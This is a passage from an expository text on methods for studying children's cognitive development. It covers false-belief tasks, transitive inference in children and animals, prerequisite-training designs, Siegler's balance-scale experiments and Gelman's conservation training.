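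Scott, Roby and Setoh later made the comparison more directly in *2.5-year-olds succeed in identity and location elicited-response false-belief tasks*. They tested 96 toddlers and varied the wording of the practice questions. When the question word, either "where" or "which", stayed the same from practice to test, 36 of 48 toddlers pointed to the right container, compared with only 26 of 48 when it changed. Getting used to being asked questions was therefore not enough. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the original study.

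A separate group in Munich got a similar result in German. *Continuity in false belief understanding from 33 to 52 months of age* (Sodian, Kaltefleiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that 72% of 75 children passed at 33 months. An earlier German replication included some of the same children, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, the success rate of about three in four seems reliable.

Other attempts to make false-belief tasks easier have done less well. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts reported in 2013 that children under four could pass a version acted out with Duplo toys. Priewasser, Fowles and colleagues (2019), in *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl*, gave this version and a standard one to 73 children aged 32 to 51 months, and found no sign that the Duplo version revealed an earlier understanding. A redesign can even make a task harder. In a supposedly easier interactive task, a mistaken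 person points to one box and the child has to choose the other. According to *Actions do not speak louder than words*, children aged three to four and a half did worse on this than on ordinary questions, probably because they found it hard not to follow the pointing finger.

### Whether the easier task still tests understanding

Taking the apple out of the story may have given toddlers an easier way to get the right answer. In *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?*, Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017) suggest that the practice questions taught toddlers to point to where things are. With the apple gone, they might have pointed to the last place it had been, which is also where Emma believed it was. This strategy gives the wrong answer in the standard task.

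Scott, Setoh and Baillargeon (2017), in *Reply to Rubio-Fernández et al*, ask why toddlers would have used this strategy after practice with two pictures but not after practice with one. That is a fair question about the younger toddlers, but the older ones succeeded in both cases. To help settle the matter, the story could have Ethan move the apple to the other container before taking it away, while Emma is still outside. Toddlers would then point to the second container if they follow the apple, and to the first if they consider what Emma believes.

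Fenici and Garofoli (2020), in *An associationist bias explains different processing demands for toddlers*, propose that the toddlers merely associated Emma, the apple and the container where she had put it. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2020), in *Reply to Fenici and Garofoli*, object that toddlers should rely more on associations when a task is demanding, yet these toddlers succeeded only when the task was easy. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a toddler who does not understand the question may point at random, so practice with questions could also help a child who relies on associations.

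Scott, Roby and Setoh used a second story to test a different kind of false belief. Ava puts a ball in a box and leaves. Her friend Lily discovers that the ball turns into a toy bunny, and Ava comes back in time to see Lily walk off with the bunny. Ava does not know that the bunny is her ball, so she should still look for the ball in the box. With matching practice questions, 17 of 24 toddlers pointed to the box. This result counts against the view, held by some psychologists, that young children can keep track of where a person last encountered an object but not of what the person takes the object to be. However, the right answer is again the place where the main character put the object, so a child who relies on that association would also pass.

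Sodian and colleagues instead retested their 75 children at 52 months. In one test, the children discovered that a tube for sweets contained a toy piglet and had to say what someone who had never looked inside would think was in it. A child who had passed the apple test by following the apple would have no advantage on this test. But children who had passed the apple test at 33 months were somewhat more likely to pass the tube test, even after the researchers controlled for language and inhibitory control at 52 months. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

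In the other test, Paul thought his mittens were in the closet when they were really in his backpack, and the children had to say where he would look. This test is more like the apple test, but the correlation was only 0.18, too low to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that the children found it hard to ignore the mittens' real location. Inhibitory control may also help children learn about beliefs, not only show what they know. With around 70 children in each comparison, the difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance.

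Even the standard task may have a shortcut. Many children who have just started to pass it answer wrongly when the person in the story is *not* mistaken. The psychologist William Fabricius attributes this to a simple rule that children rely on until six or seven: anyone who has not seen everything that happened will get it wrong. The rule gives the right answer about Sally but the wrong one about someone who left the room briefly and missed nothing important. The rule could not have helped the toddlers in the apple study, because both containers were empty and Emma would have been wrong whichever she chose.

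Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested Fabricius's rule against another explanation, that children are confused when an adult asks them something so obvious. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, describe the most informative condition, a story about two people, only one of whom is mistaken. The contrast between them makes it sensible to ask about each person, and a child who followed Fabricius's rule would get one of the two questions wrong. Children generally got both right. Fabricius replied that the four-and-a-half-year-olds had done no better than chance, but Rakoczy and Schidelko point out that he had included children who failed an ordinary false-belief test. Those who passed it answered at least 75% correctly at every age. The researchers had not set out this analysis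 clearly in advance, so it needs repeating, but it is good evidence that children who pass the standard task are not just following Fabricius's rule.

### When skills compete for the same capacity

The group-by-task design assumes that help with one skill leaves the others unchanged. Cole and Means question this assumption because many psychologists believe that people can do only a limited amount of mental work at once, so a learner may be able to do every step of a task separately but not together.

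They illustrate this with a study of addition that Resnick and Glaser described in 1976. Children worked with wooden blocks in three columns: squares worth a hundred, bars worth ten and single cubes. They first learned to write the number of blocks in each column, which was never more than nine. They then learned to exchange blocks, for example ten cubes for one bar. Finally, the researchers gave them columns with more than nine blocks, so that they had to exchange some before writing the number.

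Children who had exchanged blocks quite well as a separate exercise made mistakes during the full task. When they had fourteen cubes, they typically took away ten and wrote a 4 but forgot to add a bar to the tens column. A tester who saw only the full task might have concluded that the children did not know how to exchange blocks.

A second group had the same lessons, but while learning to write the numbers, these children sometimes saw a column with more than nine blocks, and the teacher told them that they did not yet know how to solve it. They learned to check each column before writing anything. When they later came to the full task, they did not make the exchange errors, although their extra training had been in checking, not exchanging. Cole and Means attribute this to checking having become more automatic, which left the children more capacity for the exchange. Alternatively, the second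 group may simply have learned a better order of steps, stopping to deal with a full column before writing, whereas the first group had always written a number straight away.

If Cole and Means are right, an improvement after help does not identify the skill that was missing. Suppose a toddler can manage 10 units of mental work at once. Keeping track of Emma's belief takes 4 units, understanding and answering the question takes 4, and holding back the wrong answer takes 4. The total is 12, so the toddler fails. If practice questions reduce the work of understanding and answering to 2 units, the total falls to 10 and the toddler succeeds. But a simpler story that reduced the work of tracking the belief by 2 units would have worked too. The toddler has all three skills, but a researcher who tried only one kind of help would probably conclude that the skill it targeted was missing.

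In Setoh and colleagues' account, a child can fail either because one skill is too weak or because the skills together require too much. Rubio-Fernández and colleagues object that this makes the account too flexible. When the apple stayed in the story, practice did not stop toddlers from pointing to it, and Setoh and colleagues blamed weak inhibitory control. If practice had helped, they could have counted that in their favour too. In their 2017 reply, Scott, Setoh and Baillargeon say they expected practice not to help in this case, because three-year-olds in an earlier study had failed the standard task despite being asked several "where" questions beforehand. This answers the charge that they explained the result only afterwards. But they had no separate measure of how much mental work a toddler can manage, and without one it is hard to predict which kind of failure will occur.

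Researchers can partly distinguish limited capacity from a missing skill by testing each skill separately, then all of them together, and by trying several kinds of help. If a child can do every step separately and does better on the whole task whichever step the tester makes easier, limited capacity is the likelier cause. If only one kind of help works, and the child also fails the step it makes easier when tested on that step alone, the child probably lacks that skill.

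## Memory training and transitive inference in children

If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cass, then Ann is taller than Cass. This conclusion is a *transitive inference*, and the two statements it follows from are its *premises*. Piaget believed that children can first make such inferences at about seven. In his test, the experimenter stands stick A next to stick B, which is slightly shorter, then puts A away and stands B next to C, which is shorter still. The child has to say whether A or C is longer without seeing them side by side.

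Piaget thought that younger children lacked the logic of transitive inference (Bouwmeester, Vermunt and Sijtsma, 2007, *Development and individual differences in transitive reasoning*). To infer that stick A is longer than stick C, a child has to see B as both shorter than A and longer than C, but he believed that young children think of a stick simply as long or short. However, a child who understands the logic will still fail if they forget whether A or B was longer. Remembering the premises is therefore a prerequisite skill, and some psychologists suspected that younger children lacked only this skill. In 1959, Braine reported that five-year-olds could make the inference once they had learned the premises. Smedslund objected that these children might merely have labelled A "long" and C "short".

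### Five coloured sticks

Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, tried to rule out both forgetting and labels. In Gelman's description of the procedure, four- to six-year-olds, who typically fail Piaget's test, learned about a set of five sticks of different colours, from A, the longest, to E, the shortest. The sticks stood in a box that hid their lower ends, and their tops stuck out equally, so the children had to go by colour.

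The experimenter first trained the children on A and B, asking both which was longer and which was shorter. The children then learned B and C, C and D, and D and E, and finally practised all four pairs in random order. To pass the training, they had to get 90% correct, according to Wright (2020), in *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research*. The experimenter then tested them on all ten possible pairs without telling them whether they were right, using the four familiar pairs to check their memory. The other six pairs were new.

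The extra sticks were meant to prevent labelling. With three sticks, A is always the longer one and C always the shorter one, so a child can answer that A is longer than C without thinking about B. With five, only A and E have a consistent label, because B, C and D are each longer in one training pair and shorter in another. Five of the six new pairs include A or E, so B and D are the only new pair that a child can't solve with labels.

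A child who guessed would get this pair right half the time. Wright reports scores of 78% at age four, 84% at five and 88% at six, while Gelman puts the highest score at 92%. The children who remembered the two relevant premises best (B with C, and C with D) also tended to do best on B and D. Bryant and Trabasso predicted the inference score by multiplying the two memory scores, much as in the multiplicative model. A child who gets each premise right 90% of the time should get B and D right about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) if the inference never fails. The children's scores are close to those predicted this way, as expected if memory was the only obstacle.

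Bryant and Trabasso concluded that young children can make transitive inferences, and that Piaget had mistaken forgetting for a lack of logic. Their training was a form of compensation, because it gave the children four facts to use in the test without improving their memory in general. But learning the four facts took a lot of practice, and the children may have learned something else from it.

### Reading the answer off a list

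The children may have learned the order of the colours, as they might learn the days of the week, and so could see that B came before D without working anything out during the test. Gelman thinks they probably did this. Trabasso's own later research also supports this explanation. Children learned the pairs at the two ends of the series first and the middle pairs later, as people often do with lists. People and animals also tend to answer faster when two items are further apart in the series, whereas someone who worked through the premises one at a time should take longest over A and E, which are four steps apart.

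Trabasso did not think this was a serious objection. Adults also solve such problems by imagining the items in a line, and he argued that combining separate pairs into a line takes some understanding of transitivity. On this view, the children made the inference during training and only had to recall the result in the test. This is plausible if the children built the line themselves. But Chapman and Lindenberger (1992), in *Transitivity Judgments, Memory for Premises, and Models of Children's Reasoning*, point to later studies in which children combined the premises only when the task made the order easy to notice. Bryant and Trabasso had introduced the pairs in order, from the longest stick to the shortest, so the children may have had less of the order to work out themselves.

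Trained children may not even need a list. Wright describes a study by Stromer and colleagues, who taught two unrelated five-item series to a five-year-old and two adults with a similar mental age. The learners then had to compare B from one series with D from the other. Their training gave them no basis for choosing either item, but they chose B every time. The study tested only three people, but their answers suggest that each item had acquired its own rank or value, which they used even where it had no meaning.

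### Monkeys, rats and pigeons

Animals can also learn this task. In the usual version, an animal gets a reward for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then chooses between B and D. Bryson and Leong (2007), in *Primate errors in transitive 'inference'*, list successes by monkeys, rats and pigeons. Few psychologists credit pigeons with the kind of logic that Piaget had in mind, so many have looked for simpler explanations.

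One is that some of an item's value rubs off on the items that appear beside it. Suppose that an item's basic value is the share of its pairs in which choosing it earns a reward, and that it also gains a tenth of the average basic value of its partners:

| Item | Basic value | Average for its partners | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
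| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

B and D are rewarded equally often, but B has appeared beside A, which is always rewarded, and D beside E, which never is. An animal that picks the item with the higher total value will get all ten pairs right. This explanation needs adjusting for Bryant and Trabasso's children, who had to name the shorter stick as well as the longer one, so either stick in a pair could be the right answer. But the children could have linked each colour with the word "longer" in much the same way.

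Bryson and Leong favour a different explanation, in which the animal learns a few rules and tries them in a fixed order. For example, it might choose A if it is there, otherwise avoid E if it is there, otherwise avoid D if it is there, and otherwise choose B. When the animal is shown B and D, the first two rules do not apply, so it avoids D and takes B without having to compare them. The same rules give the right answer for every other pair.

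Tests with three items at once can distinguish such rules from a list. An animal that avoids D when it sees B, C and D still has to pick between B and C, and will be wrong half the time if it picks at random. An animal with a complete list should always choose B. Animals using the rules should choose the highest item 75% of the time, the middle one 25% and the lowest one never, averaged over the possible sets of rules and all groups of three. McGonigle and Chalmers found that squirrel monkeys chose them 78%, 22% and 1% of the time. The monkeys did well when two of the three items were identical, so seeing three objects did not simply confuse them. Young children also made mistakes with three different items, which is hard to explain if they had learned a complete list.

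Simple reward learning does not explain all the animal results, however. In *Transitive Inference in Humans (Homo sapiens) and Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues gave monkeys and people many trials with only the last two items of a seven-item list, F and G, before teaching them the whole list. F earned many rewards in these trials, which should have made it hard to learn that F ranks below nearly everything else. The extra trials did not disrupt later learning, so the monkeys and people may have learned something about the order and not just the value of each item. This makes the monkeys look more capable, but it doesn't show that they or the children used the premises to deduce the answer.

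### Attempts to repeat the result

Wright and Smailes (2015), in *Factors and processes in children's transitive deductions*, say that researchers have found Bryant and Trabasso's 1971 result very hard to repeat with children of about four. Bryant and Trabasso reported that all their age groups learned the pairs quickly, but in one of the studies Wright and Smailes cite, Riley and Trabasso (1974) needed five days to train the children.

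Training to a set standard also affects which children reach the test. Kallio found that about a third of children failed to learn the premises well enough to continue, and many studies exclude such children. In one study that Bryson and Leong describe, children had to give 32 correct answers in a row in one stage and 24 in another, and the researchers dropped anyone who needed more than 200 trials in either. Dropping these children makes sense if the aim is to test only those who remember the premises. But children who can already put the sticks in order may find the training easier, because one ordered list is easier to remember than four separate facts. A high score on B and D could then partly reflect which children passed the training.

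Wright compared a trained task with an untrained one in 121 children aged about seven and a half. In the untrained task, 77 children saw three rods of different colours, two at a time. They repeated back which rod in each pair was longer, answered a question about the two rods they had not seen together, and then answered questions about the original pairs again. Each child did this with four sets of rods. The other 44 children learned about five sticks on a computer, in a version of the 1971 task. They went through the four pairs five times, with a test after each round.

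Wright suspected that all this testing had tired the children. In a second experiment, he showed new children each pair more often but tested them only twice. He calls the three rods B, C and D so that the critical question has the same name in every task:

| Task | Children | Premises correct | B and D correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rods, no training | 77, aged about 7 | 85% | 76% |
| Five sticks, five rounds with tests | 44, aged about 7 to 8 | 57% | 56% |
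| Five sticks, more viewing and fewer tests | 71, aged 5 to 10 | 65% | 62% |

The seven-year-olds did much better on the untrained task, but this is weak evidence about children who have learned the premises thoroughly, because those in the five-stick group had barely learned them. Forgetting could explain the whole difference. After the three-rod task, children got one premise right 83% of the time and the other 87%. Allowing for lucky guesses, they knew the first about 66% of the time and the second about 74%, so they knew both about half the time. If they always made the inference when they knew both premises and guessed otherwise, they would compare B and D correctly about three-quarters of the time, as they did. The same calculation predicts 51% for the first five-stick group, which scored 56%.

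Wright adjusted for memory statistically and still found that the three-rod group did better. But a standard adjustment assumes that each gain in memory helps by the same amount, which is unlikely when the child needs both premises at once.

The three-rod result is more informative on its own. The children had just repeated both premises correctly, yet they chose the wrong rod about a quarter of the time. If they guessed whenever they did not make the inference, they made it on only about half of the questions. Some may have forgotten a premise within a few seconds of repeating it, since their memory was no longer perfect afterwards. Otherwise, they had the facts they needed but did not put them together, much as a language model may state two facts correctly but fail to combine them.

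### Does a correct inference depend on remembering the premises?

If forgetting is what holds children back, those who remember the premises should make the inference more often than those who do not. If memory makes no difference, the probability of a correct inference (T) is the same among children who remember the premises (M) as among children in general:

P(T | M) = P(T)

Brainerd and Kingma reported in 1984 that children who remembered the premises were no more likely to make the inference. This seemed to contradict both Piaget's account and Bryant and Trabasso's. Brainerd and Kingma proposed that children rely on their memory of a general pattern, such as "things get bigger towards the right", rather than on the exact premises. Brainerd and Reyna later developed this idea into *fuzzy-trace theory*, which holds that people usually reason from the gist of what they have learned rather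 than from its details.

Chapman and Lindenberger had a simpler explanation for these results. Brainerd and Kingma had laid out the objects in order of size, so a child could tell which of two objects was longer by seeing which was further to the right. Such a child doesn't need the premises, so remembering them should make no difference. Reyna and Brainerd replied that children who use a visible row of objects may still be able to reason, just as people who use a scratch pad may still be able to add. Chapman and Lindenberger thought the task was more like giving people piles of objects to count, so that they could find the total without adding. This comparison seems better, because the children could read the answer from the positions of the objects, whereas someone with a scratch pad still has to do the sum.

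Reyna and Brainerd also pointed out that other researchers had found no link with memory in tasks without such a row. Chapman and Lindenberger therefore reanalysed their own data from 120 children aged about seven to nine. The children had compared the lengths of three, four or five sticks and the weights of three or four balls, and position gave nothing away. The final question was always about the two ends of the series:

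| Task | Correct if they remembered all premises | Correct if they did not | Gave the premises as their reason | Share needed to detect a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sticks | 80 of 103 (78%) | 7 of 17 (41%) | 46% | 42% |
| Four sticks | 51 of 78 (65%) | 27 of 42 (64%) | 12% | 25% |
| Five sticks | 31 of 47 (66%) | 37 of 73 (51%) | 3% | 14% |
| Three balls | 72 of 100 (72%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 28% | 38% |
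| Four balls | 61 of 94 (65%) | 16 of 26 (62%) | 8% | 31% |

Only the three-stick task showed a statistically significant link between memory and inference. But Chapman and Lindenberger showed that the test could easily miss one. Suppose that some children reason from the premises, and so always remember them and answer correctly, while memory and answers are unrelated among the rest. If *m* is the share of all children who remember the premises, *j* the share who answer correctly and *N* the number of children, the test will detect a link only if the share who reason from the premises is at least:

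1 / (1 + √[*N*(1 − *m*)(1 − *j*) / (3.84 × *m* × *j*)])

The figure 3.84 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With 120 children, of whom 83% remember the premises and 70% answer correctly, as in the three-ball task, the formula gives 38%. So more than a third of the children could be reasoning from the premises without the test detecting it. When most children remember the premises and most answer correctly, many would do both even if the two were unrelated, and few other children are left for comparison.

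Chapman and Lindenberger looked at how children explained their answers to find those who did use the premises. Every child who cited all the premises had remembered them and answered correctly. This is not very surprising, since a child can hardly cite premises it has forgotten, and one who has just said that A is longer than B and B longer than C is unlikely to choose C. In the three-stick task, another 48 children remembered both premises but gave some other explanation or none. Only 25 of them chose the right stick, about as many as if they had guessed. Some may have reasoned correctly and been unable to explain it, but there cannot have been many, or the group would have scored higher.

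Other studies also found that remembering the premises is not enough for transitive inference. Bouwmeester and colleagues tested 409 children aged 4 to 13 and found some who remembered the premises but could not make the inference. Wright and Dowker, in *The role of cues to differential absolute size in children's transitive inferences*, found that six-year-olds remembered the premises as well as seven-year-olds did, but relied more on the visible sizes of the objects when those sizes conflicted with the premises.

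A link between memory and inference can also arise without any reasoning. In the two tasks Wright analysed for this, children who did well on the premise pair C and D tended to do well on the inference pair B and D, with correlations of 0.45 for three rods and 0.49 for five sticks. Memory for the other premise pair, B and C, had no clear link with the inference in the three-rod task and a slightly negative correlation with it (−0.22) in the five-stick task. A child who combines the premises needs both of them, but one who has merely learned to avoid D will get both pairs containing D right. The dependence test can therefore miss children who reason and count others who do not.

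### Keeping the premises in view

Leaving the premises where the child can see them removes the need for memory more directly. Wright did this in a third experiment with towers of coloured blocks. One tower had block B on top of block C, and the other had C on top of D. The child got a spare B and a spare D and had to say which should go on top in a new tower. A white block under the second tower kept D off the bottom, so children could not simply copy the two blocks' positions. Other children watched cartoon races in which B beat C and C beat D, and had to remember the results to predict whether B or D would win a race between them.

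| Age | Towers, premises in view | Races, premises from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 53% | 48% |
| 5 to 6 | 56% | 60% |
| 6 to 7 | 71% | 69% |

The youngest children did no better than chance on either task, and scores on both improved with age. If younger children failed only because they forgot the premises, they should have done much better with the towers. The race results also count against the idea that labels make three-item tasks easy, because B had only won and D had only lost, yet the youngest children still could not say who would win. But the two tasks differed in other ways, and each child answered only three questions. Some of the youngest may not have realised that the new tower had to follow the order of the other two, which the experimenter showed them only through two practice examples.

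Wright concludes that long training encourages children to learn associations, while the three-item tasks require deliberate reasoning. He notes that scores on the three-item tasks rose with age, while scores on his second five-stick task did not, even though the children who took it ranged from five to ten. But he had excluded 26 of the original 97 children because they remembered the premises poorly, which could have hidden an improvement with age. In one study he cites, only 60% of adults passed the trained task after learning the premises perfectly, so failing it is poor evidence that someone cannot reason.

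Bryant and Trabasso were right that forgetting can make a child look illogical, and their training did help young children choose correctly between two sticks they had never compared. It is less clear that four-year-olds deduced the answer, and the results with the towers suggest that many cannot, even with the premises in front of them. A better test would first check that the children understood the task, then keep a five-item series in view and use new items for each question. If four-year-olds passed, neither long training nor fixed labels could explain their success.

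## Teaching the prerequisite, then teaching the skill again

Some children could not say which block belonged on top even with both towers in front of them, but they may still have been able to learn. If a researcher tries to teach them and the lessons fail, the next step is to look for a prerequisite that the lessons relied on, teach it, and repeat the same lessons. If the lessons work the second time, the children were already able to learn the skill and lacked only the prerequisite.

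### Four groups of learners

The full experiment starts with learners who lack both the target skill and the suspected prerequisite. The researcher divides them at random into four groups. One group gets prerequisite training and then lessons in the target skill, another gets only the lessons, another gets only the prerequisite training, and the last gets neither. Learners who miss a part should spend the same time with the experimenter on something unrelated, because attention and practice can raise scores by themselves. Everyone then takes the same test of the target skill. These invented scores show what the results might mean:

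| Both | Lessons only | Prerequisite training only | Neither | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Without the prerequisite, learners could not learn the skill, or could not show that they had learned it |
| 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% | Learners already had the skill but could not show it, or the prerequisite training taught it |
| 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% | The lessons work without the prerequisite training |
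| 70% | 45% | 45% | 20% | Each kind of teaching helps separately |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | The teaching was poor, or learners lack something else |

Researchers often look for an *interaction*, meaning the lessons help more after prerequisite training than without it. In the first row, the lessons add 50 points after the training and nothing without it. In the fourth row, they add 25 points either way, so there is no interaction.

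An interaction does not prove that the missing prerequisite blocked learning. In the multiplicative model, suppose learners apply the target skill correctly 40% of the time and the prerequisite 50% of the time. Lessons in the target skill raise its rate to 80% for everyone who gets them, and training in the prerequisite raises its rate to 100%. The group with neither scores 20% on the task, the two groups with only one score 40%, and the group with both scores 80%. The lessons add 20 points without the training and 40 points with it, even though they taught the target skill equally well in both cases.

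Even the first row has two explanations. Learners who got only the lessons may have learned nothing, or they may have learned the skill but been unable to show it without the prerequisite. A fifth group, which gets the lessons first and the prerequisite training afterwards, can separate these possibilities. These learners should be able to perform the task after the prerequisite training if the lessons taught them the skill, but should still fail if they couldn't learn from the lessons without the prerequisite.

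### Checking what the training changed

When prerequisite training does not help, it may have failed to teach the prerequisite, so researchers need to test the prerequisite as well as the target skill. Gelman describes a study in which Holland and Palermo taught four- and five-year-olds to use the words "more" and "less" correctly. The children learned the words fairly easily, but their success in the lessons was unrelated to whether they passed a test of Piaget's with questions about amounts. Children therefore probably don't fail the test because they confuse the two words. The researchers could have concluded almost nothing from the study if the children had not learned the words.

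When the training helps, a *transfer test* on different material shows whether learners learned more than the trained answers, and a delayed test shows whether the gain lasts. Piaget asked for both kinds of evidence from researchers who claimed to have taught children to pass his tests. Norton (1980), for example, tested 126 kindergarten and first-grade children immediately after two training sessions and again two weeks later.

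Blakey and Carroll used all of these checks in *A Short Executive Function Training Program Improves Preschoolers’ Working Memory* (2015). They gave 54 four-year-olds four sessions of either training or other activities. The trained children improved more in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They also did better on a memory task that looked little like the training, and the benefit was still there three months later.

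At that point the trained children also did better on a test of mathematical reasoning. Their better memory may have helped them learn more mathematics in the meantime, or keep track of the questions during the test. Comparing groups with and without mathematics lessons would have made it easier to distinguish these explanations, since the first predicts that trained children gain more from the same lessons.

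### Why five-year-olds did not learn from the balance scale

The best-known experiments of this kind began with a lesson that worked for older children and failed for younger ones. In *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976), the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that people predict what a balance scale will do by following one of four rules:

- **Rule I:** the side with more weights goes down. If the weights are equal, the scale balances.
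- **Rule II:** the same, except that if the weights are equal, the side with its weights farther out goes down.
- **Rule III:** always consider both weight and distance, but guess when one side has more weight and the other has more distance.
- **Rule IV:** multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results.

Siegler chose problems on which these rules lead to different answers. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe six types, which should produce the following scores:

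| Problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight, same distance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Different weight, same distance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same weight, different distance | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict, heavier side goes down | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, side with more distance goes down | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, scale balances | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

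Siegler gave 24 problems to 120 girls aged five, nine, thirteen and seventeen, and credited a girl with a rule if it fitted at least 20 of her answers. Someone guessing at random would match Rule I this closely less than once in a million attempts. He could assign a rule to 107 of the girls. Most of the five-year-olds used Rule I, and only eight girls of any age used Rule IV. When he asked the girls how they had solved the problems, over 90% gave explanations that matched the rule he had inferred from their answers.

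He then taught five- and eight-year-olds who all used Rule I. After each prediction, he took away the blocks that held the scale level, so the child could see what happened. Some children practised on problems that Rule II solves but Rule I mostly does not, and others on problems that called for Rule III. On a later test without feedback, children of both ages had gained from the Rule II problems, but only the eight-year-olds had gained from the Rule III problems.

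The two age groups had started with the same answers, so they differed in some way that the first test had not measured. The five-year-olds had learned Rule II in the same way, so they could follow the lesson and learn from seeing the scale move. Siegler watched the younger children and suspected that they were not *encoding* distance, that is, not taking it in and storing it.

To test this, he asked children to study an arrangement of weights on a scale and then copy it from memory on a second scale. Eight-year-olds were equally accurate about the number of weights and their distance from the middle. Five-year-olds were fairly accurate about the number but much less accurate about the distance. Further experiments ruled out lack of time and misunderstanding of the instructions as explanations for the younger children's errors.

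Both the five-year-olds and the eight-year-olds followed Rule I, predicting by weight alone, but the eight-year-olds still remembered the distances. The rule is therefore not enough to explain why the five-year-olds copied the distances poorly.

Siegler next taught children to count both the weights and the pegs and to describe what they saw, as in "four weights on the third peg". Afterwards, the five-year-olds copied distance as accurately as weight, so the training had worked as intended. However, they still used Rule I to predict which side would go down. When he repeated the Rule III lessons, the five-year-olds gained as much as the eight-year-olds.

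These results cover all four conditions of the design. Five-year-olds used Rule I if they had no teaching, only Rule III lessons, or only encoding training, but they improved after encoding training and lessons together. The lessons-only result came from the earlier experiment, so the four conditions were not random groups tested side by side. Even so, encoding training alone clearly had not taught the rule, and the same lessons had failed without it.

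Besides helping children see the pegs, the encoding training may have hinted that pegs matter, since an adult had the children count them. The hint did not change the children's predictions at first, but it could have given them something to try once they saw that their predictions were wrong. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could tell another group that the pegs are important without teaching the children to count or describe them. If this group learned just as much from the lessons, the children had needed the hint more than practice at encoding.

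The five-year-olds had learned Rule II even though it also requires distance. Rule II uses distance only when both sides have equal weights, and distance is easier to notice when it is the only difference between them. The children's copying was also inaccurate rather than random. They probably encoded distance well enough for the simplest problems but not reliably enough to learn from the harder ones.

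Researchers in China later came closer to the full design. They split 88 children, about five years old on average, into four groups and gave them 25 mixed problems. One group rebuilt each arrangement on a second scale before predicting, which should have made distance harder to miss. Another got feedback on whether each prediction was right, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Hardly any children reached Rule II if they only rebuilt the arrangements or did neither. About 30% reached it with feedback alone, and significantly more did with both.

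Only the children given both kinds of help improved during the session on problems where the side with less weight but more distance goes down. They also did worse than the untaught children on problems where the heavier side goes down, as the table predicts for children who have given up Rule I but cannot yet combine weight and distance. However, the children given both kinds of help also removed the supporting blocks themselves and had a longer session, so better encoding may not be the only reason they learned more.

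McClelland and Jenkins offer another explanation of how children who give the same answers can differ in what they are ready to learn. They built a small neural network, a program that learns by changing the strengths of connections between simple units. One part received information about weight and another about distance. Training gradually changed the connections to bring the network's predictions closer to what the scale did. In such a network, the connections for distance can grow stronger for some time before they change an answer. Two networks could therefore both seem to follow Rule I while one was much closer to using distance.

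On this account, encoding develops by degrees, and a few lessons might speed up a change already under way. This fits the finding that five-year-olds were worse at remembering distance but could still do it. If so, a researcher should measure the prerequisite directly before choosing whom to teach, because two children with the same score on the target task may need different lessons.

### Attention and conservation

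After Siegler's encoding training, children's predictions did not change until he taught them the rule. In other experiments, training a supposed prerequisite was enough to make children pass. Many of these experiments concerned *conservation*, the understanding that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. In Piaget's test of number, the experimenter lines up ten red checkers opposite ten blue ones, and the child agrees that there are as many of each. The experimenter then spreads out the red ones. Children of about five typically say that there are now more red checkers, and Piaget concluded that they lacked a concept of number.

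Rochel Gelman thought these children might be attending to the wrong property. A row of checkers has length and spacing as well as number, and the experimenter changes the length in front of the child just before asking the question. In a 1969 experiment, she worked with five-year-olds who had failed conservation tests of number, length, liquid and mass (such as the amount of clay).

Gelman trained the children on number and length only. In each problem, the child saw three rows of counters or three sticks, two of which matched in number or length, and had to choose two that were the same or two that were different. The arrangement varied, so a child who judged by how the rows or sticks looked overall would often be wrong. Gelman gave feedback on each choice. Some children in comparison groups saw the same materials without feedback. Others got feedback while picking out matching toys, which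 gave them practice with "same" and "different" but not with quantities.

After the training, the children were almost always right on conservation tests of number and length. They were also right about 60% of the time on liquid and mass, which they had not practised. The gains lasted at least two to three weeks, and the comparison groups improved much less. Gelman concluded that young children fail conservation tests because they pay attention to irrelevant features.

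The results for number and length are weak evidence for this conclusion, because the training may have taught conservation as well as attention. A child who is rewarded for matching a long row of five counters with a short row of five is learning that a longer row does not always contain more counters, which is a large part of what the conservation test measures.

The results for liquid and mass are harder to explain in this way, because the training did not involve pouring water or reshaping clay. Either the children already understood something about these amounts, or they had learned a general habit of answering "the same" when things look different. An experimenter can check for this habit by pouring a little water away while pouring the rest into a different glass. A child who understands conservation should say that the amount has changed, whereas a child who has only learned the habit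 will still say "the same".

Evidence from much younger children supports the view that children know something about number beforehand. In later experiments, Gelman secretly changed a small set of objects and watched how children aged two and a half to five reacted. When she added or removed an object, they said somebody must have done so. When she only spread the objects out or changed their colour, they noticed but said the number was the same. However, these sets had no more than about five objects, which young children can count, while Piaget's rows had ten. The children who failed his test may have needed to learn that what they knew about three objects also holds for ten.

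Children can also learn conservation from surprisingly little instruction. Botvin and Murray asked two first graders who had failed conservation tests to discuss the questions with three who had passed. Other children who had failed the tests just listened to the group's conflicting answers. Both the talkers and the listeners improved greatly, not only on mass and weight but also on number and amount, which the group had not discussed.

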